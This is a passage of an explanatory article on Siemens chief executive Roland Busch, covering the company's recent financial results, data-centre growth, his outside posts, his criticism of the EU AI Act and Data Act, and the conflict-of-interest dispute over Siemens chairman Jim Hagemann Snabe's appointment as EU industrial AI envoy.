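| 2022 | €72.0bn | €10.3bn | 15.1% | €4.4bn |
| 2023 | €77.8bn | €11.4bn | 15.4% | €8.5bn |
| 2024 | €75.9bn | €11.4bn | 15.5% | €9.0bn |
| 2025 | €78.9bn | €11.8bn | 15.4% | €10.4bn |
| 2026 | €83.4bn | €13.3bn | 16.3% | €9.5bn |

Two of the falls had little to do with how the businesses performed. Net income dropped in fiscal 2022 largely because Siemens wrote down its remaining stake in Siemens Energy by €2.7 billion. Revenue fell in fiscal 2024 because Siemens had stopped counting Innomotics, which it was about to sell.

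Busch points out that revenue grew by an average of 8% a year from fiscal 2021 to 2025, compared with 2% in the previous decade. The high inflation of 2022 and 2023 and the recovery from the pandemic both helped. Excluding currency effects, acquisitions and disposals, growth had slowed to 5% by fiscal 2025, then rose to 8% in fiscal 2026.

Siemens reported Industrial Business profit of €13.292 billion for fiscal 2026, up 13%, and net income of €9.474 billion, down 9%, according to EconoTimes' *Siemens Posts Record Industrial Profit, Sees 9% to 11% Revenue Growth* (2026). Net income fell because the fiscal 2025 figure included a €2.1 billion gain from the sale of Innomotics. Without that gain, net income would have been about €8.3 billion in fiscal 2025 and would have risen about 14% in fiscal 2026.

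That is probably a little generous, because fiscal 2025 also included costs from buying Altair and Dotmatics. Without the gain and those costs, Siemens's adjusted earnings for that year were €10.71 per share. Fiscal 2026 earnings on the company's usual measure were €11.76 per share, about 10% above that adjusted figure, helped in part by US tariff refunds.

In November 2026 Siemens raised its medium-term targets. It now aims for annual revenue growth of 7% to 11%, up from 6% to 9%, and for adjusted earnings per share to grow by more than 10% a year. The targets exclude Healthineers.

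The Supervisory Board extended Busch's contract for five years from 1 April 2025. Siemens said the decision showed support for his strategy and cited three years of record financial performance.

Investors' reactions have been less consistent. Siemens shares fell by roughly 6% in November 2025 after the company's profit forecast for fiscal 2026 fell short of analysts' expectations, according to Particle's *Siemens Touts Faster Growth and Tech Pivot, Plans Big Healthineers Stake Cut*. Dina (2026) reported in *Siemens CEO* that they fell by 6% again in August 2026, although Siemens had just raised its forecast. In response to doubts about China, Busch said that Siemens was "very competitive" there. The shares rose strongly on the November 2026 results, but *Aktie zieht an!* (2026), a German market report, said that many investors still found the new strategy too vague.

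Busch usually responds by citing shareholder returns. Including dividends, Siemens shares returned 143% from the end of September 2020 to the end of fiscal 2025, compared with 87% for the DAX, Germany's main share index. Earnings in fiscal 2026 also beat the forecast that had disappointed investors. Neither result addresses the complaint that Siemens's plans for the future are vague.

### How much of the growth comes from data centres?

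Siemens sells the switchgear, power distribution, cooling controls and building technology that data centres need. Its data-centre revenue rose 40% to €2.9 billion in fiscal 2025, and by more than 50% to €3.1 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. If it kept growing at that rate in the final quarter, it rose by about €1.5 billion over the year, about a third of the €4.5 billion increase in group revenue.

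Data centres account for a larger share of new orders. Their orders more than doubled to nearly €6 billion in those nine months, an increase of at least about €3 billion, while the group's total orders rose by about €7 billion. At Smart Infrastructure, orders rose by 42% between April and June 2026, but by less than 20% excluding data centres. Busch and Bienert warned that orders could fluctuate because several are very large.

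Busch did not create this demand. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Siemens Raises Outlook as AI Orders Flow in* (2026) noted that it has also benefited Schneider Electric of France and ABB of Switzerland, two of Siemens's main competitors. But Siemens was ready to meet the demand. By the end of 2025, Smart Infrastructure's profit margin had risen year on year for 21 quarters in a row, a run that began about two years before ChatGPT set off the AI boom. Matthias Rebellius, who ran the division until 2026, deserves much of the credit for that.

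Software is a better test of Busch's own decisions, and its results have been good but less spectacular. Revenue from the digital business rose by 18% in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, helped by the acquisitions of Altair and Dotmatics. Excluding acquisitions, recurring software revenue at Digital Industries was 11% higher in the April-to-June quarter than a year earlier. In fiscal 2025, Digital Industries' total revenue had fallen by 4%, and Siemens's growth came mainly from electrical equipment and trains, as Smart Infrastructure grew by 9% and Mobility by 10%.

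## Board seats, business associations and the dispute over European AI rules

Besides running Siemens, Busch holds about a dozen posts on boards, in associations and at universities. The fullest list, in Siemens' *Roland Busch, Dr. rer. nat* (2024), dates from October 2024, so some of the smaller posts may have ended since.

### Posts outside Siemens

Busch sits on the supervisory boards of two other listed companies: Siemens Healthineers and Munich Re, which insures insurance companies. He is about to leave the Healthineers board as Siemens gives up control of the company. In early November 2026 the board proposed successors for Busch and its other departing members, according to *Siemens Healthineers schlägt vier neue Aufsichtsräte vor* (2026). Healthineers also plans to drop "Siemens" from its name, a change Busch called "the logical next step" in *Brand transition* (2026).

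His posts in business associations give him a say in what industry asks of governments. He is on the boards of the Federation of German Industries (BDI) and of ZVEI, the association of electrical and electronics manufacturers. He also belongs to the European Round Table for Industry (ERT), a group of chief executives and chairs of large European companies. An undated member profile, ERT's *Roland Busch*, confirms the BDI, ZVEI and Munich Re posts. He was due to speak about European sovereignty at a BDI event on 22 June 2026, according to the programme in BDI's *Roland Busch*. Associations need positions that many companies can accept, so their statements are a poor guide to his own views.

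His posts in Asia bring him contacts rather than power. He chairs the Asia-Pacific Committee of German Business, which represents German companies in the region. According to the 2024 list, he also sits on an advisory committee of business leaders in Shanghai, where he once worked, and on the advisory board of Tsinghua University's business school in Beijing. In Washington he belongs to the Business Council, an association of chief executives.

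Busch chairs the University Council of FAU, the German university where he studied, and is a trustee of the foundation behind ESMT, a business school in Berlin. He is also vice chairman of the Karl Heinz Beckurts Foundation, which promotes cooperation between research and industry.

### What the two laws require of a machine maker

The AI Act, as the EU passed it in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few uses and imposes most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. AI in a machine counts as high-risk if it is a safety component and EU product law requires an outside body to assess the machine.

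A packaging machine might use an AI camera system to stop the blade when it detects a hand. If the machine needs an outside assessment, its maker must analyse the risks of the AI, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and make sure that a person can step in. These duties would normally not apply to software that only suggests a better conveyor speed.

The Data Act has applied since September 2025 and covers data that connected products generate. A factory owner who buys a networked motor can demand its data from the manufacturer free of charge and, where technically feasible, in real time. The owner can also have the manufacturer send the data to another company, such as an independent repair firm. Neither the owner nor that company may use the data to develop a competing product. The manufacturer may use non-personal data only under a contract with the owner.

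If the data contain trade secrets, the two sides have to agree on how to protect them. The manufacturer may refuse to hand them over only in exceptional cases, when it can show that serious economic damage is highly likely. The Act also gives cloud customers the right to switch providers.

### Busch's statements from July 2025 to November 2026

In July 2025 Busch gave a joint interview to the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* with Christian Klein, chief executive of the German software company SAP. Busch called the AI Act a key reason why Europe was falling behind and the Data Act "toxic" for digital business models, according to Business Today's *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation*. Alphabet, Meta and other companies had recently written an open letter asking the EU to delay its AI rules. Busch declined to support it because he thought a delay would not fix the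 basic problems, and he wanted the EU to revise the laws instead.

Klein said Europe needed to reform its rules on access to data before worrying about computing centres. Busch agreed that Europe had a "treasure trove of data" it could not yet use. In a television interview the same month, he said Germany had to exploit these data (Gallu and Crook, 2025, *Siemens CEO says Germany has big industrial data set for AI push*). The interview was mainly about an initiative by more than 60 companies to bring at least €100 billion in new projects to the German economy.

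Nine months later, at the Hanover trade fair in April 2026, Busch said that most of the €1 billion Siemens was putting into industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden. He said Siemens would give priority to the United States and China if the EU did not adapt its rules. He could not explain to shareholders "why I'm investing money in an environment where I'm being held back", according to The Star's *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules*. Chancellor Friedrich Merz, also in Hanover, promised to push for freeing industrial AI from the EU's "straitjacket".

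The European Commission had already proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. It would delay the rules for high-risk AI by up to 16 months, simplify the reporting of cybersecurity incidents and ease data protection rules for training AI models. Busch considered these changes too limited.

By early June 2026 the EU had cut back the AI Act. Stan (2026), in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire*, wrote that Siemens had helped bring this about. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, also says Siemens lobbied to soften it, according to Padovanews' *Hagemann Snabe’s Influence on EU Policy*.

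In August Busch complained to *Welt am Sonntag* that passing an AI Act or a Data Act takes perhaps two years, during which AI models may have moved on six or eight times. The AI Act took more than three years, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. But much of the Act regulates what AI is used for, and a camera that guards a blade is a safety device whichever model runs it.

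He also opposed broad EU tariffs on Chinese goods, though he accepted that a few targeted ones might be justified. He argued that tariffs that protect uncompetitive companies backfire, and that Europe's trouble with China comes partly from strong engineers there who adopt new technology quickly. trend.at's *Siemens-Chef warnt vor zu viel Regulierung bei KI* (2026) reports these remarks. His view also suits Siemens, which has a large business in China that a trade war could hurt.

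On 23 November the news agency dpa published a longer interview with Busch, which the Ostfriesen-Zeitung ran under the title *Siemens-Chef zum KI-Wettkampf*. He called industrial AI a once-in-a-century opportunity for Germany and Europe and said overregulation was still the biggest obstacle. He now specifically demanded that manufacturers be able to use the data their products generate, and that trade secrets be effectively protected.

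He also complained that a company launching a new technology has to comply with different laws in 27 countries. He suggested using "enhanced cooperation", an EU procedure that lets at least nine member states adopt common rules without waiting for the rest. This might speed up lawmaking, but companies would then face one set of rules inside the group and others outside it. The AI Act and the Data Act, by contrast, apply directly in all 27 countries.

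### Who may use a machine's data?

Busch argues against the two laws that machine data are different from personal data and that machines already have their own safety rules. In his view, a second layer of rules therefore adds cost without making anyone safer, and companies will respond by investing elsewhere.

He made the point about data most bluntly in Hanover, where he called it "complete nonsense" to treat machine data like personal data. A motor's temperature reveals nothing about anyone's private life, but the Data Act mainly concerns which business may use the data, the machine's manufacturer or its buyer, rather than privacy. Buyers have reason to care because a machine's running hours can show how busy a factory is, and a repair firm that cannot get the data may be unable to compete with the manufacturer's own service department.

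Siemens answers this in a position paper filed in the German parliament's lobby register and dated the same day as the BDI event. Siemens (2026) argues that businesses, unlike consumers, can look after themselves, that they have long shared data under contracts, and that a compulsory rule only adds lawyers and paperwork. The company wants the EU to exempt dealings between businesses from the Data Act's rules on access to product data and on switching cloud providers.

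The paper is less convincing on why European manufacturers need this. Siemens complains that they have to negotiate the use of data with each customer, so "holdouts", the customers who refuse, may leave gaps in the data used to train AI. But if contracts work as well as Siemens says, needing one should not be such a handicap.

The annex also proposes changes to individual articles in case the full exemption is rejected. Customers, who now have a legal right to their data free of charge, would get them on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms". Manufacturers could pass non-personal product data to third parties for legitimate commercial purposes, whereas the law now lets them do so only to fulfil their contract with the customer. Siemens also sees no need for the rule that lets a customer have data sent directly to another company, because the customer can request the data and pass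 them on. Under the full exemption, however, that right to request data would no longer apply between businesses.

Its concern about trade secrets is more persuasive. Readings from a machine may reveal how it works, and a manufacturer cannot take a secret back once a rival knows it. The ban on building a competing product helps only if the manufacturer can discover and prove a breach. The Commission has proposed also allowing refusal to share data when there is a high risk that the secret will leak to countries with weaker protection. Siemens considers this insufficient and wants to exempt any data that could reveal a trade secret, unless both sides have agreed on and implemented safeguards. Such a broad exemption would also be easy to abuse, because the manufacturer knows best what its data reveal.

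Busch's "treasure trove" of data is largely in the factories and buildings of Siemens customers, and the Data Act was an attempt to make it available by giving those customers control. Siemens could even benefit when its software analyses machines built by other companies, because the customer can demand the data from those companies. Busch would rather give manufacturers more freedom. That might well produce better AI models sooner, but customers would have less say over data from their own machines.

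### Two sets of rules for one machine

Busch has a stronger case on safety rules. Machine makers already have to comply with the EU's Machinery Regulation, which will oblige them to assess and reduce the risks of autonomous systems. The AI Act covers many of the same dangers in different terms, for example for a camera that guards a blade. A small manufacturer without a legal department may find it hard to tell which requirements fall under which law. Padovanews notes that Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, has also criticised parts of the AI Act.

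The AI Act overlaps with existing product law less than Busch suggests. Most industrial AI has no safety function, so the duties for high-risk systems do not apply to it. The Act as passed in 2024 also let manufacturers combine its tests and documents with those product law already required.

Busch has not shown that the extra rules fail to improve safety. In the dpa interview he said it was very complicated to make AI's variable output predictable enough for industry, which is a good reason to require tests and logs for AI with a safety function. The EU could put these requirements in the Machinery Regulation alone. That would meet his objection to double regulation, but the manufacturer would still have to do most of the compliance work.

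The position paper gives more detail on costs, but only for the Data Act. Modern trains and buildings contain thousands of sensors. Siemens says engineers must keep checking, for each signal, how they capture the data, who may have access and whether any of the data are personal. According to the company, this would add up to millions of reviews across tens of thousands of products, and manufacturers would respond by installing fewer sensors. The paper gives no estimates in euros or working hours. A company could presumably check a type of sensor once and apply the result to every train that carries it.

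### Would the money really leave?

Both laws apply to goods sold in the EU wherever the manufacturer is based, so moving research to the United States does not exempt a product from them. An American company selling a networked machine in Bavaria has the same duties as Siemens. Siemens writes that non-EU competitors "freely use" machine data to train AI. That may be true of data from American factories, but the Data Act does not stop Siemens from using data from its American customers either. European companies are at a disadvantage only to the extent that more of their customers are in Europe.

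Regulation can still affect where a company develops AI. If engineers can train a model on American data this year but need two years of negotiations to collect the same data in Europe, they will probably start in America. Siemens also has other reasons to invest there, including strong demand from American data centres, so Busch's warning does not show how much of the €1 billion would have gone to the United States anyway.

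The sum is also small compared with what Siemens spends on research. Busch's remarks in November fit poorly with the threat. When dpa asked where the money for industrial AI should come from, he said that it did not need huge subsidies and that German companies would pay for the development themselves, using data they already had.

### The AI risks he discusses

Busch describes unpredictable output more clearly than any other technical risk. He also worries about losing business secrets, and says he uses Claude Code and Gemini only in versions that protect Siemens data. He is concerned about Europe's dependence on foreign technology too, and hopes a lead in industrial AI would help reduce it.

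In August he also played down the danger of a financial bubble. He called the current spending the biggest bet on technology in history, but said much of the money came from companies with large cash flows rather than from borrowing.

Busch treats the fear of losing jobs to AI mainly as a problem of attitude. He told dpa that people in China ask what is new, while Germans first worry about jobs and what else the technology might do. He proposed talking more about the benefits, such as eliminating diseases, but that doesn't tell workers whether AI will replace them.

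In these interviews he does not discuss criminals or hostile states using AI to attack factories and power grids, AI agents that go beyond their instructions, or the possibility that advanced AI could escape human control. Reporters mostly asked him about competition and regulation, so the omissions are weak evidence of what he thinks. But Siemens wants AI to help run factories and grids, which makes attacks and disobedient agents practical questions for the company, and a case for lighter rules would be stronger if it addressed them.

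### The Siemens chairman as EU adviser

On 3 June 2026 the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, chairman of the Siemens Supervisory Board, as its special envoy for industrial AI. He advises Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on speeding up the use of AI in industry. The post is unpaid and runs until 31 March 2027. Snabe suspended his seats on the advisory boards of Google Cloud and the AI company C3.ai but remained chairman at Siemens.

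Forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament, led by Benifei, asked the Commission to publish its assessment of possible conflicts of interest. They argued that one established company's interests differ from those of European industry as a whole, which includes start-ups and small firms (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*).

Four campaign groups went further and demanded that the Commission revoke the appointment. They argued in their letter of 10 June, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), that no safeguard could remove the conflict of interest. They also objected to Snabe's board seats at Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power for data centres, and at the investment company Temasek. A campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory, one of the four groups, added that he owned shares in AI companies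 worth millions of euros, according to Engelbrecht-Bogdanov's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (2026).

The Commission does not regard Snabe's Siemens post as a conflict of interest. Eunews (2026) reported that a spokesperson promised "very solid, robust, and targeted safeguards" but would not describe them, citing data protection. Another spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission fully supported the AI Act and that Snabe's job was to promote innovation.

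That separation is hard to maintain when Busch calls overregulation the biggest obstacle to industrial AI. Anyone advising the Commission on how to spread the technology will soon have to consider whether to change the rules. Snabe's knowledge of industry is a fair reason to ask his opinion, but as chairman he also has a legal duty to act in the interest of Siemens. Suspending two advisory seats while keeping that post leaves the most obvious conflict in place. The complaints concern Snabe and the Commission and do not accuse Busch of any part in the appointment.

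The campaign groups had received no reply to their letter by 10 September, when the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry. The Ombudsman asked the Commission to answer the letter, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). Bertuzzi notes that in 2015 the Ombudsman found that the Commission had failed to deal with similar concerns about another special adviser, the German politician Edmund Stoiber.
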